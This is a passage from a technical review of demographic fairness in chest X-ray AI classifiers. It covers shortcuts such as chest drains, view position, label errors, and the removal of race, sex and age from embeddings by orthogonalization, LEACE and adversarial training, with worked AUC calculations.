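For effusion, the nearest equivalent is again a chest drain, because doctors use drains to remove fluid as well as air. If a drain is still in place after the fluid has gone, a classifier that relies on drains would score the image too high. For cardiomegaly, the equivalents are pacemakers and the wires that hold the breastbone together after heart surgery. If one group receives these treatments more often, its AUC could differ for that reason alone. Olesen and colleagues tested neither effusion nor cardiomegaly.

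*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* found that pacemakers marked one of the clusters in which its cardiomegaly classifier was least accurate, although only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations. Accuracy in that cluster was 0.76, compared with 0.87 overall, but the AUC was 0.87, about the same as the overall AUC. The classifier detected 77% of enlarged hearts there, compared with 47% overall, and gave false positives on 24% of images without one, compared with 6% overall. It gave high scores in this cluster but still ranked the images well. The study did not equalise the share of patients with pacemakers across sexes or races, so the effect of pacemakers on those AUC gaps remains unknown.

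Removing sex from an embedding would not solve this kind of problem, because the drain signal that the classifier relies on would remain. At most, removal might incidentally weaken that signal, since drains and sex are correlated.

### X-ray view and image processing

The direction of the X-ray beam makes a larger difference to cardiomegaly detection than race or sex. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the AUC was 0.90 for 2,960 back-to-front images, 0.85 for 16,032 front-to-back images, and 0.85 or 0.86 for every race and sex group. The clusters also differed mainly in view and in whether the image showed tubes or other devices. Of the race and ethnicity categories, only "Pacific Islander" was significantly associated with a cluster.

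Groups with different proportions of each view would have different AUCs even if the classifier treated them identically, but the effect is modest. Suppose the AUC is 0.90 for back-to-front images, 0.85 for front-to-back images, and halfway between for pairs of images from different views. A group with 10 percentage points more back-to-front images would then have an AUC about 0.005 higher. A gap of 0.02 would require a difference of about 40 points.

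In *CLARiTy*, as in the mammography example, the AUC was higher on all images together than on either view alone. For one version of the network, the average AUC over all findings was 0.808 on all NIH images, 0.803 on back-to-front images and 0.786 on front-to-back images. Bedside patients, whose images are usually front-to-back, tend to be sicker, which probably makes it easier to rank an image with a finding above one without it when the two come from different views.

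Lotter's 2024 study of image acquisition found that view position and other technical settings contribute substantially to a network's ability to predict race. Correcting for such factors, for example by setting a separate decision threshold for each view, reduced underdiagnosis in the affected groups. These thresholds require no information about race and do not change the subgroup AUCs.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried to remove such signals from the image before the network sees it. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 34,400 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient, and tested it there and on CheXpert. They compared the unprocessed images with three alternatives: blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping the image to a box around the lungs, and evening out the contrast.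 They also measured how strongly the embeddings encoded race. The results on the CheXpert images were:

| Processing | AUC for predicting race | AUC for findings | Average AUC difference between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lungs only | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which weakened race encoding on CheXpert with little loss of accuracy. But weaker race encoding did not consistently mean smaller AUC gaps between races. Showing only the lungs reduced race encoding the most, yet left the gaps unchanged and lowered the AUC for findings by almost five points. Evening out the contrast left race encoding unchanged but narrowed the gaps nearly as much as cropping did. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping slightly widened the gaps, from 0.033 to 0.035.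 The paper gives no margins of error for the gaps, and changes of 0.01 or less may be due to chance.

### Race and age as shortcuts

If a classifier uses race or age as a shortcut, removing that information should narrow the gap. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested this directly. Their method works as follows, with age as the example:

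1. Build a network with one shared part, which produces the embedding, and two final layers. One final layer predicts the finding and the other predicts age.
2. During training, multiply the age layer's corrections to the shared part by a chosen number. A positive number makes the embedding encode age more strongly, and a negative number makes it encode age more weakly. Zero gives an ordinary classifier.
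3. Freeze the shared part and train a new final layer to predict age. A small average error means that the embedding encodes age strongly.
4. Measure how much the true and false positive rates for the finding change with age.
5. Repeat this with 25 different multipliers and five random starting points for each, and check whether the networks that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates.

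A consistent link indicates a shortcut. If the error rates are equally unequal however strongly the network encodes age, something else is the cause.

For pleural effusion, the researchers used NIH images, in which patients with an effusion are on average three years older than patients without one. They also made a biased training set, with a larger age difference, and a balanced one with almost none. Since a larger age error means weaker encoding, a negative correlation in this table is a sign of a shortcut:

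| Training set | Age difference | AUC of the ordinary classifier | Correlation of age error with unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (significant) |
| Biased | 11 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (significant) |
| Balanced | almost none | 0.883 | +0.12 (not significant) |

The biased set produced the highest AUC and the most unequal error rates. With the original set, weakening the age encoding seemed to make the error rates slightly more equal, but it lowered the overall AUC. Balancing the training images made the error rates more equal without lowering the overall AUC.

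Networks that encoded age about equally strongly could still differ widely in fairness. Among networks with an average age-prediction error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the balanced set and by about 47% in those trained on the biased set.

For cardiomegaly in CheXpert, the researchers varied how strongly the network encoded whether a patient was Black or White. Networks that encoded race more strongly had more unequal error rates (correlation 0.47). Some networks with weaker encoding had more equal error rates than the ordinary classifier and the same AUC. This is the best evidence among these experiments that removing race information could help.

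However, Brown and colleagues measured error rates, not AUC. If all of one group's scores shift by the same amount, its error rates can change while its AUC stays the same. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the cardiomegaly classifier detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, and gave false alarms in 11% of Black patients without an enlarged heart, compared with 6% overall. Its AUC for Black patients was within 0.01 of its overall AUC. A race shortcut would lower a group's AUC only if its effect varied from image to image, for example because the network recognised race more confidently in some images than in others.

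An age shortcut can change the AUC of a race or sex group more easily than a shortcut based on the attribute that defines the group, because each group includes patients of different ages. A classifier that uses age as a shortcut may rank an older patient without an effusion above a younger patient with one.

Comparisons between models give conflicting results on whether stronger encoding of demographics goes with larger performance gaps. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes work in which the models that best predicted demographics had the largest error gaps, but Gupta and colleagues found no consistent link between encoding and AUC differences in their Rad-DINO classifiers.

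### Errors in the labels

A subgroup AUC can also be wrong because the labels are wrong. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) raised this problem in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a response to the underdiagnosis study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Researchers can correct for group differences in age or disease prevalence by resampling or adjusting thresholds, as long as the same appearance gets the same label in every group. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the same appearance gets different labels, and relabelling may be the only remedy.

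The usual test set does not help reveal label bias, because its labels come from the same reports as the training labels. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, a classifier that has learned to miss it too will agree with the test labels, and the audit may show no gap. A fair classifier that detects the missed cases will appear to make mistakes, so the audit could rate the unfair classifier as better.

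The effect on the AUC is easy to calculate if the errors are unrelated to the scores. Let p be the share of images labelled positive that really show the finding, and q the share of images labelled negative that really do not. Then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

Suppose the true AUC is 0.90 and the finding is as common as in the CheXpert sample, at 41% for effusion and 12% for cardiomegaly:

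| Label errors in the group | Measured AUC, effusion | Measured AUC, cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% of images with the finding labelled negative | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 5% of images without the finding labelled positive | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Missed cases therefore distort the AUC more for effusion, and false positive labels more for cardiomegaly. If labels missed about 16% of effusion cases in one group and none in another, they would create an AUC gap of 0.04, about the size of the gaps between Asian and Black patients in the foundation model audit.

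Real label errors are probably not random. Doctors are more likely to miss small effusions, which a classifier also tends to score low. Labelling these hard cases as negative can raise a group's measured AUC, so a classifier might appear to work best for the group whose diagnoses are least accurate. Without better labels, it is not clear whether a group's measured AUC is too high or too low.

Label errors also affect what a classifier learns. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) relabelled 25% of one group's positive training images as negative. It trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on correct labels. When a network could not easily tell the two groups apart (an AUC below 0.9 for predicting the group), the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. The model then had to apply the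 same rule to both groups, and the correctly labelled group's images kept that rule accurate. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy when the groups were easier to tell apart.

In MIMIC-CXR, mislabelling images from one sex also significantly lowered accuracy for the other. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) suggests that the model learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer images to learn each rule from.

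Removing demographic information might help in this case, because a classifier that cannot tell the groups apart cannot learn a separate, faulty rule for one of them. Networks can predict both race and sex from chest radiographs with an AUC well above 0.9, so a classifier could learn such a rule for these groups. But the experiments measured accuracy at a threshold and used correct test labels, which auditors of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR do not have. On those datasets' existing labels, a debiased classifier that had stopped copying the doctors' errors could have a lower AUC for the underdiagnosed group than the classifier it replaced.

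## Removing race, sex and age from finished embeddings

Editing the embeddings takes the fewest resources of any way to debias a classifier built on a frozen foundation model. Researchers remove the part of each embedding that varies with the patient's race, sex or age, then train the final layer on what is left. This works even with models whose owners keep the weights private. The best-known version for chest radiographs is orthogonalization, which Weber and colleagues proposed in the study mentioned earlier.

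### Orthogonalization as a regression

Put the embeddings of n images into a table E, with one row per image and one column per embedding entry. A second table, X, holds the protected features. It has the same rows and a column each for age, female sex, Black race and Asian race, so White men are the reference group. Assume that X also has a column of ones, which acts as the intercept of a regression. The corrected embeddings are

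Ẽ = (I − P)E, with P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix. P projects each column of E onto the columns of X, so PE is the best linear prediction of the embeddings from age, sex and race. Orthogonalization subtracts this prediction, so Ẽ contains the residuals from regressing each embedding entry on the protected features.

Weber and colleagues compute P from the QR decomposition, X = QR, which avoids inverting a matrix. The columns of Q are perpendicular to each other, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of X, so P = QQᵀ.

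For example, suppose one embedding entry has the values 1 and 3 for two images from group A, and 5 and 9 for two images from group B. X has a column of ones and a column that is 0 for images from A and 1 for images from B.

1. The decomposition gives Q the columns (½, ½, ½, ½) and (−½, −½, ½, ½).
2. Multiplying each column by the four values and adding up gives 9 and 5.
3. The projection is 9 times the first column plus 5 times the second, or (2, 2, 7, 7). These are the two group means.
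4. Subtracting the projection leaves −1, 1, −2 and 2.

A regression would have an intercept of 2 and a coefficient of 5 for group B, and its residuals would be the same four numbers.

A linear classifier's raw score is the weighted sum of the embedding entries, before the sigmoid function. Every column of Ẽ is uncorrelated with age, sex and race, so any raw score computed from Ẽ is too. When Weber and colleagues regressed the raw scores on the protected features after the correction, every coefficient was 0 and every p-value was 1. This result follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the classifier has become fairer.

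### Results in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Weber and colleagues tested three sources of embeddings. One was the foundation model that Glocker and colleagues audited, for which ready-made embeddings of MIMIC-CXR are public. Another was CheSS, a network that learned from 4.8 million South Korean radiographs without disease labels. The last was a DenseNet-121 trained to detect findings, in one version for each dataset. They trained a logistic regression on the original embeddings and another on the corrected ones, ten times each from different random starting weights. The average results were:

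| Embeddings | Effusion AUC | Cardiomegaly AUC | Share of effusions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, foundation model | 0.870 → 0.859 | 0.780 → 0.775 | 61% → 49% |
| MIMIC-CXR, CheSS | 0.802 → 0.792 | 0.750 → 0.751 | 51% → 32% |
| MIMIC-CXR, DenseNet | 0.797 → 0.781 | 0.737 → 0.736 | 51% → 30% |
| CheXpert, CheSS | 0.792 → 0.798 | 0.789 → 0.791 | 62% → 61% |
| CheXpert, DenseNet | 0.804 → 0.801 | 0.799 → 0.793 | 69% → 67% |

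For effusion, the correction lowered the overall AUC by one to two points in MIMIC-CXR and changed it by less than a point in CheXpert. By these figures, the AUC for cardiomegaly barely changed, but the paper's supplement gives lower corrected values for MIMIC-CXR (0.767, 0.742 and 0.727), which would be losses of about a point.

The last column shows a larger change that the AUC does not capture. In MIMIC-CXR, the classifiers detected far fewer effusions after the correction, while their false positive rates fell by three to seven points. The likely cause is that Weber and colleagues project the test embeddings on the test patients' own protected features, which centres the test images on zero, like the training images. By the published accuracy figures, about 33% of the MIMIC-CXR test images show an effusion, compared with about 25% of the dataset as a whole. Part of the average difference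 between the test and training embeddings therefore reflects disease, and centring removes it, which lowers the scores. In CheXpert, where the training and test patients are alike, detection hardly changed.

Weber and colleagues also trained linear models to predict the protected features. With the foundation model's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR, the correction lowered the AUC for predicting sex from 0.979 to 0.507 and for identifying Black patients from 0.871 to 0.509. The average error in predicting age rose from 8.0 to 11.0 years. These models have the same limitation as the regression, because linear models cannot detect what a linear correction has removed.

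The paper's main evidence on fairness is a bar chart of the difference, in per cent, between each group's AUC and the overall AUC for White, Black, Asian, male and female patients. Weber and colleagues write that the correction reduced the disparity "in most cases" but do not discuss the exceptions. They give numbers for only one bar, where one group's difference went from −12.54% to −7.76% for effusion in MIMIC-CXR with the CheSS embeddings.

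They do not name the group, but it is probably Asian patients, because the first version of the paper, *Unreading Race* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023), reported stronger disparities in MIMIC-CXR than in CheXpert, especially for Asian patients. It also reported that the correction fully removed the deviations of Asian and Black patients for cardiomegaly in CheXpert, but there was little to remove, since the audits described earlier found cardiomegaly gaps of at most three points in that dataset.

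The gap narrowed from −12.54% to −7.76% mostly because the group's own AUC rose after the correction, by 0.03 to 0.04 on either reading of the percentages. The overall AUC fell by 0.01, which accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the narrowing.

But the result for Asian patients rests on seven people. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 3,041 images of 257 patients, of whom 205 are White, 45 Black and 7 Asian. The seven Asian patients supplied 130 images. Even if each of those images came from a different patient, the standard error of an AUC of 0.70 would be about 0.05, assuming a third of the images show an effusion. Some of this error cancels because the before and after figures use the same images, but seven patients are too few to show whether other Asian patients would benefit. The published standard deviations, most of them 0.002 or less for these two findings, come from ten runs that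 vary the starting weights but use the same patients, so they don't measure how much the results would change with different patients.

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2025) claim in the abstract of the follow-up conference paper, *Preventing Sensitive Information Leakage via Post-Hoc Orthogonalization*, that the correction removes the influence of protected features and keeps performance competitive. The abstract no longer mentions subgroup disparities.

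### Centring the groups moves the deviation but not the ranking

A deviation can shrink or grow after orthogonalization even when no group's images are ranked any differently. Suppose X contains one categorical attribute, such as race, and the classifier keeps its weights. The regression then predicts each group's mean embedding, so the correction subtracts the mean embedding m of the patient's own group. For an image with embedding z and a classifier with weights w, the raw score changes from

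w·z + b to w·z + b − w·m

The last term is the same for every image in a group, so it shifts all of that group's scores by the same constant. This leaves their order, and therefore the subgroup AUC, unchanged. The overall AUC can change because it also depends on comparisons between patients from different groups.

Take the normally distributed scores from the earlier example, with means of 0 and 1.5 in group A for images without and with the finding, and 0.8 and 2.3 in group B. The groups are of equal size, but now 20% of the images in A and 60% of those in B have the finding. The average score is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 in A and 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.7 in B. Subtracting these averages gives:

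| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Means in A, without and with the finding | 0 and 1.5 | −0.3 and 1.2 |
| Means in B, without and with the finding | 0.8 and 2.3 | −0.9 and 0.6 |
| Subgroup AUC, A and B alike | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Positive from B outscores negative from A | 0.948 | 0.738 |
| Positive from A outscores negative from B | 0.690 | 0.931 |
| Overall AUC | 0.888 | 0.803 |
| AUC deviation, A and B alike | −0.032 | +0.053 |

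Both groups go from below the overall AUC to above it, although the classifier ranks the images within each group exactly as before. An auditor who looked only for groups below the overall AUC would conclude that the correction had worked, but the size of the deviations would suggest that it had made things worse.

The correction also overshoots. Group B's average score was 1.4 higher than group A's. A shift that made a given score mean different things in the two groups accounted for 0.8 of this, and the finding being more common in B accounted for the other 0.6. Centring removes both, so B's scores end up 0.6 too low instead of 0.8 too high. At a threshold of 0.75, the original classifier missed 6% of the findings in B and gave false alarms on 52% of the images without one. After the correction, a threshold of 0.45 leaves A's error rates unchanged, at 23% missed and 23% false alarms, but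 in B the classifier misses 44% and gives false alarms on 9%.

For a classifier with fixed weights, setting a separate threshold for each group could have the same effect as the projection. Based on Weber and colleagues' regressions, projecting the foundation model's embeddings would raise Black patients' raw scores for effusion by 0.694 relative to White patients' and lower them for cardiomegaly by 0.145. These shifts are in the right direction to offset the uneven error rates in Glocker and colleagues' audits, but they would not change the subgroup AUCs.

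He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, derived a general formula for this cost. Suppose the score separates images with and without the finding by Δ standard deviations in both groups, and let β be the difference in prevalence between the groups. If a correction forces the average scores of the two groups to be equal, the two kinds of cross-group pairs have AUCs of

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) and Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2)

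The lower AUC comes from comparing positives from the group where the finding is more common with negatives from the other group. These pairs always outnumber the reverse kind, so the overall AUC falls. With Δ = 1.5 and β = 0.4, the formula gives 0.738 and 0.931, as in the table. In MIMIC-CXR, effusion is 11 percentage points more common in White patients than in Black patients. If Δ were again 1.5, the first kind of pair would lose about three AUC points and the reverse kind would gain two to three, compared with unshifted scores. These changes largely cancel, so equalising average scores by race should barely affect the overall AUC.

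A subgroup's own AUC can change in three ways:

- **The researchers refit the classifier.** A classifier trained on the corrected embeddings has different weights and can rank the images differently. Weber and colleagues did refit theirs.
- **X includes another attribute.** If X holds both race and sex, the correction shifts women's scores relative to men's, which can change the order of images among Black patients. It still cannot change the order among Black women.
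- **X includes a continuous feature such as age.** The correction then moves every patient by an amount that depends on age.

Age had by far the largest effect in Weber and colleagues' regressions. With the foundation model's embeddings, ten more years of age raised the predicted odds of an effusion by 52%. Removing this effect would lower an 80-year-old's raw score by 1.27 relative to a 50-year-old's. If the older patient is healthy and scored 0.5 while the younger has an effusion and scored 0.2, the correction fixes their order. But it reverses a correct order if the older patient has the effusion and scored 1.0 while the younger is healthy and scored 0.2. Whether a group's AUC rises depends on which kind of pair is more common in it.

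The age correction may also explain the AUC gain in the group that produced the −12.54%. A patient's radiographs are all labeled with nearly the same age, so the correction shifts their scores up or down together. With seven patients in the group, a few chance shifts could raise the AUC by 0.03.

### Correcting one patient at a time

Orthogonalization would pose a practical problem for hospitals because it needs the protected features of each new patient. Staff would have to enter a patient's race before the system could score a radiograph, and a wrong entry would change the score. With the foundation model's embeddings, recording a White patient as Black would raise the raw score for effusion by about 0.69, which doubles the predicted odds.

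The method also needs a batch of patients, because Weber and colleagues compute a new projection from each set of test images. If the set is a single image, the regression fits it perfectly, and the corrected embedding, which is the residual, is all zeros whatever the radiograph shows. The same happens to the only Asian patient in a larger batch, because the coefficient for Asian race fits that one image exactly. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from small samples vary widely and suggest at least ten samples per protected feature. A hospital could avoid the batch by reusing the regression coefficients from the training images, but it would still need each patient's record.

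One way around both problems is to put the correction into the classifier. Weber and colleagues suggest orthogonalizing its weights on training data, after which it needs only the image. Another is concept erasure, which finds the directions in the embeddings that carry an attribute and deletes them for everyone. The most common method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). For an attribute with two groups, it works as follows:

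1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the two groups' averages differ.
3. Delete each image's component along that direction.
4. Undo the rescaling.

The groups then have equal average embeddings, so no linear model can predict a patient's group better than guessing on the data used for the fit. Among all linear corrections with this property, LEACE changes the embeddings least. Only the fitting step requires the patients' attributes. The amount removed varies between images, so LEACE can change how the classifier ranks images within a group even if the classifier keeps its weights.

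Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from embeddings of 44,622 CheXpert images. The average AUC over 14 labels fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, and by about 0.01 with Rad-DINO. They measured fairness by underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier calls abnormal images "no finding", and compared each group with the largest group for the same attribute:

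| Underdiagnosis gap | BiomedCLIP | Rad-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| Patients aged 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

The gaps for younger patients shrank in both models. The change for Black patients was small with Rad-DINO and uncertain with BiomedCLIP, where the confidence interval included zero. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over were underdiagnosed slightly less often than the largest age group before removal and slightly more often after. Gaps for women and Asian patients were close to zero before and after.

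These gains are in error rates at a shared threshold. A shift in scores can produce gaps in those rates, and Askari and Golnari did not compare subgroup AUCs. They report the gaps but not each group's rate, so a narrower gap could mean that the classifier missed less disease in young patients or that it missed more in older ones. They also fitted the erasure on all patients, including the test patients, because they meant it as an experiment, not a method for hospitals.

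Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, asked why erasure lowers the AUC. The classifier may have used age and sex to guess the diagnosis, or age and disease may change the image in similar ways, so that erasing one erases part of the other. Sharma used one NIH radiograph per patient, with 3,033 showing effusion, 1,496 showing an enlarged heart and 8,000 showing no findings. Patients with a finding were on average about five years older than those without. Deleting the directions for sex and age from three models' embeddings lowered the AUC for both findings by 0.013 to 0.026.

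Sharma then paired each patient who had the finding with a patient who did not, matching on sex and on age to within two years, retrained the classifier on these pairs, and erased again. As a control, Sharma also erased directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes. On the matched pairs, erasing the true attributes lowered AUC by less than 0.001 more than erasing the random ones, for both findings and all three models. When Sharma matched on age alone, a drop of 0.002 to 0.008 remained for cardiomegaly, but it disappeared after matching on sex as well.

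The test can miss AUC losses below about 0.005, but it did detect a larger overlap when Sharma planted a disease signal along the demographic directions of the cardiomegaly embeddings. The extra loss among the pairs then rose to 0.010–0.024. So the AUC lost to erasure seems to come from comparisons between patients of different ages or sexes, where the classifier had been using those attributes as a clue. Among patients of the same age and sex, erasure did no detectable harm, but it didn't improve the ranking either. The NIH data do not record race, so Sharma could not test whether this also holds for it.

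Erasing an attribute lowers AUC more when the attribute is closely linked to the finding. He et al. used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest drain from embeddings used to detect pneumothorax, in 19,237 radiographs from a New Zealand hospital. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a drain and 11% of those without. The AUC of a linear classifier on Rad-DINO embeddings fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from pairs in which only one image had a drain. The rest came from pairs that matched on drain status. Among images without a drain, the AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

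Their alternative to LEACE equalises the average embeddings of images with and without a drain separately among images with a pneumothorax and images without one. This keeps the difference that arises only because drains and pneumothorax occur together, and the AUC was 0.865. Applied to race, the same method would remove differences between Black and White patients who both have an effusion, or both lack one, without forcing the two groups' overall average scores to be equal. Race is much less closely linked to effusion than drains are to pneumothorax, so both the damage from LEACE and the benefit of the alternative should be smaller.

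### Information that survives the correction

Groups with equal averages can still be told apart. In the four-image example, the corrected values were −1 and 1 in group A and −2 and 2 in group B. Both groups average zero, so a linear model can't separate them, but a non-linear rule can, by assigning every value farther than 1.5 from zero to group B.

Real embeddings behave in the same way. After Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to Rad-DINO embeddings, a linear model's AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. For race, the network's AUC fell from 0.804 to 0.666, still well above chance. A classifier with a hidden layer could therefore still use much of the demographic information that a linear model no longer detects. The correction also covers only the attributes included in X. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation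 Embeddings* examined insurance type as well as age, sex and ethnicity in two foundation models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and found that the embeddings leak demographic information.

Orthogonalization can even add information about the attribute it is meant to remove. Suppose that groups A and B start with the same score distributions, with means of 0 without the finding and 1.5 with it, and that the finding is again present in 20% of A and 60% of B. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score is then unrelated to group. After centring, the means are −0.3 and 1.2 in A and −0.9 and 0.6 in B, so patients with the same diagnosis differ by 0.6 on average between the groups. He and colleagues observed this effect with chest drains. They had a small neural network predict from the diagnosis and the embedding whether there was a drain. Across three models, orthogonalization raised the network's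 AUC within the diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with uncorrected embeddings.

Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, dealt with a different gap in the method. Orthogonalization makes the raw scores uncorrelated with the protected features, but the classifier's output is a probability, and the sigmoid function that produces it bends the scale. Two groups with the same average raw score can have different average probabilities if their scores are spread differently. Their solution leaves the embeddings alone and constrains the classifier during training. It minimises the usual error subject to

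(X − X̄)ᵀp = 0

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and X̄ holds the average of each column of X. In words, the predicted probabilities must be uncorrelated with every protected feature. Weber and Rügamer worked on both papers, and the new one again used published MIMIC-CXR embeddings to detect effusion. Regressing the predictions on the protected features gave these coefficients, with Asian patients as the reference for race:

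| Correction | Age | Black | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.237 | −0.483 | 0.064 |
| Orthogonalization | 0.453 | −0.117 | 0.014 |
| Constrained training | −0.011 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

Orthogonalization left about a fifth of the age effect and a quarter of the race effect, and both remained significant. With the constraint, no coefficient differed significantly from zero. The overall AUC rose by 0.02, whereas Weber and colleagues' corrections had lowered it for effusion in MIMIC-CXR. Because the constraint acts on the weights, the classifier needs patients' attributes only during training. Rügamer and colleagues caution that predictions uncorrelated with the protected features can still depend on them in other ways.

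The constraint also has the same problem as centring. It forces the average predicted probability for Black patients to equal the average for everyone else, but in MIMIC-CXR 16% of Black patients' images show an effusion, compared with 27% of White patients'. If the shared average matched the overall rate of about 25%, the classifier would overstate the risk for Black patients by nine percentage points on average and understate it slightly for White patients.

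## Debiasing while the classifier is trained

Orthogonalization and concept erasure work on embeddings from a trained network. Researchers who train the network themselves can intervene earlier by changing the weight given to each image, the loss function, or the images.

Standard training minimises the average error over all images. If L_g is the average error on the images of group g, and that group supplies n_g of the n training images, the quantity to minimise is

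Σ (n_g / n) × L_g, summed over all groups

In the CheXpert sample described at the start, White patients' images carry 78% of the weight and Black patients' images 7%.

Debiasing methods usually aim for either group fairness or minimax fairness. Group fairness requires equal performance in every group, most often equal true and false positive rates. Minimax fairness requires the best possible performance for the worst-served group, regardless of the gap between groups. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods, including both kinds, with standard training on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The labels were "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture, so the results apply only indirectly to effusion and cardiomegaly, but later studies use many of these methods for comparison.

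### Balanced sampling and worst-group training

With balanced sampling, the network trains on equally many images from each group, so every L_g gets the same weight. Reweighting has the same effect because it multiplies the errors of small groups. With the three race groups in the CheXpert sample, an image of a Black patient would count about 11 times as much as an image of a White patient. The network still learns from the same 9,261 images of Black patients, but it learns from them more often.

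GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest L_g, the error of the worst-served group. After each batch of images, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × L_g) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their errors are 0.3 and 0.5, and η is 1. The group with the larger error has 55% of the weight after one batch, and 88% after ten batches with the same errors.

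But a larger training error does not always mean a lower AUC, because the error also depends on how common the finding is. A classifier that predicted the group's prevalence for every patient would have an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.50 for cardiomegaly in Black patients and 0.37 in White patients. For effusion, the figures would be 0.63 and 0.68. GroupDRO would therefore tend to give more weight to Black patients for cardiomegaly and to White patients for effusion, even though the foundation model audit found the lowest effusion AUC in Black patients.

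Zhang and colleagues tuned every method to maximize AUC in the worst-served group, but none significantly outperformed balanced sampling on any measure. These methods included GroupDRO and two that give more weight to poorly classified images without using patients' groups. Balanced sampling sometimes outperformed standard training, especially in AUC.

### Training against an adversary

An adversary is an extra classifier that predicts race or sex from the network's embedding while the network learns to detect disease. This is the mechanism Brown and colleagues used to test for shortcuts, with a negative multiplier, −λ. An adversary for race learns to predict race as accurately as possible, but a gradient-reversal layer reverses the sign of its gradients before they reach the earlier layers. Those layers therefore minimise L_finding − λ × L_race, where λ sets the strength of the debiasing.

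The adversary can examine all patients together or compare only patients with the same diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues tested the second approach, which requires the score to be unrelated to group among patients with the finding and, separately, among patients without it. If training achieves this exactly, all groups have the same error rates at every threshold and the same AUC. An adversary that examines all patients together also removes differences that arise only from prevalence, a drawback it shares with centring.

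Correa, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning*, split each training step in two. The network first learned to predict both the findings and race, and then a reversed correction weakened the race signal. One version retrained only the layers that mattered most for predicting race and the layers after them. On radiographs from Emory University hospital, the true positive rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) was 1.33 times as high in Black patients as in White patients, and this version lowered the ratio to 1.11. The overall AUC for edema fell from 0.898 to 0.883. The paper does not report AUC by race or cover effusion or cardiomegaly.

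The pneumonia study of 2026, *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, does give the AUC for each sex. Its researchers combined balanced sampling with a gradient-reversal adversary for sex and raised λ gradually from 0 to 0.45. The test set has 250 images with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex:

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
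| Pneumonias detected, of 250 | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

The AUC gap narrowed from 0.045 to 0.026, mostly because women's AUC rose. But the gap in the true positive rate widened from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points, because nearly all the additional pneumonias that the debiased classifier detected were in men. The gap in false alarms shrank from 18 images to 6, but two thirds of the reduction came from more false alarms in men. The researchers lowered the threshold from 0.462 to 0.425 for the debiased classifier, which may account for part of the changes in error rates.

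The 0.019 narrowing of the AUC gap may be due to chance. The paper gives no confidence interval for the change in the gap, but its interval for the change in overall AUC implies a standard error of about 0.010, and the narrowing is just under twice that. The adversary alone narrowed the gap further, to 0.003, and balanced sampling alone narrowed it to 0.027, about as much as the combination did. The interval around the gap of 0.003 runs from −0.044 to 0.049, so these data cannot establish which version is fairest.

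### Levelling down

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-served groups worse off without helping the others. A group-fairness objective permits this because it penalises differences between groups regardless of which groups gain or lose.

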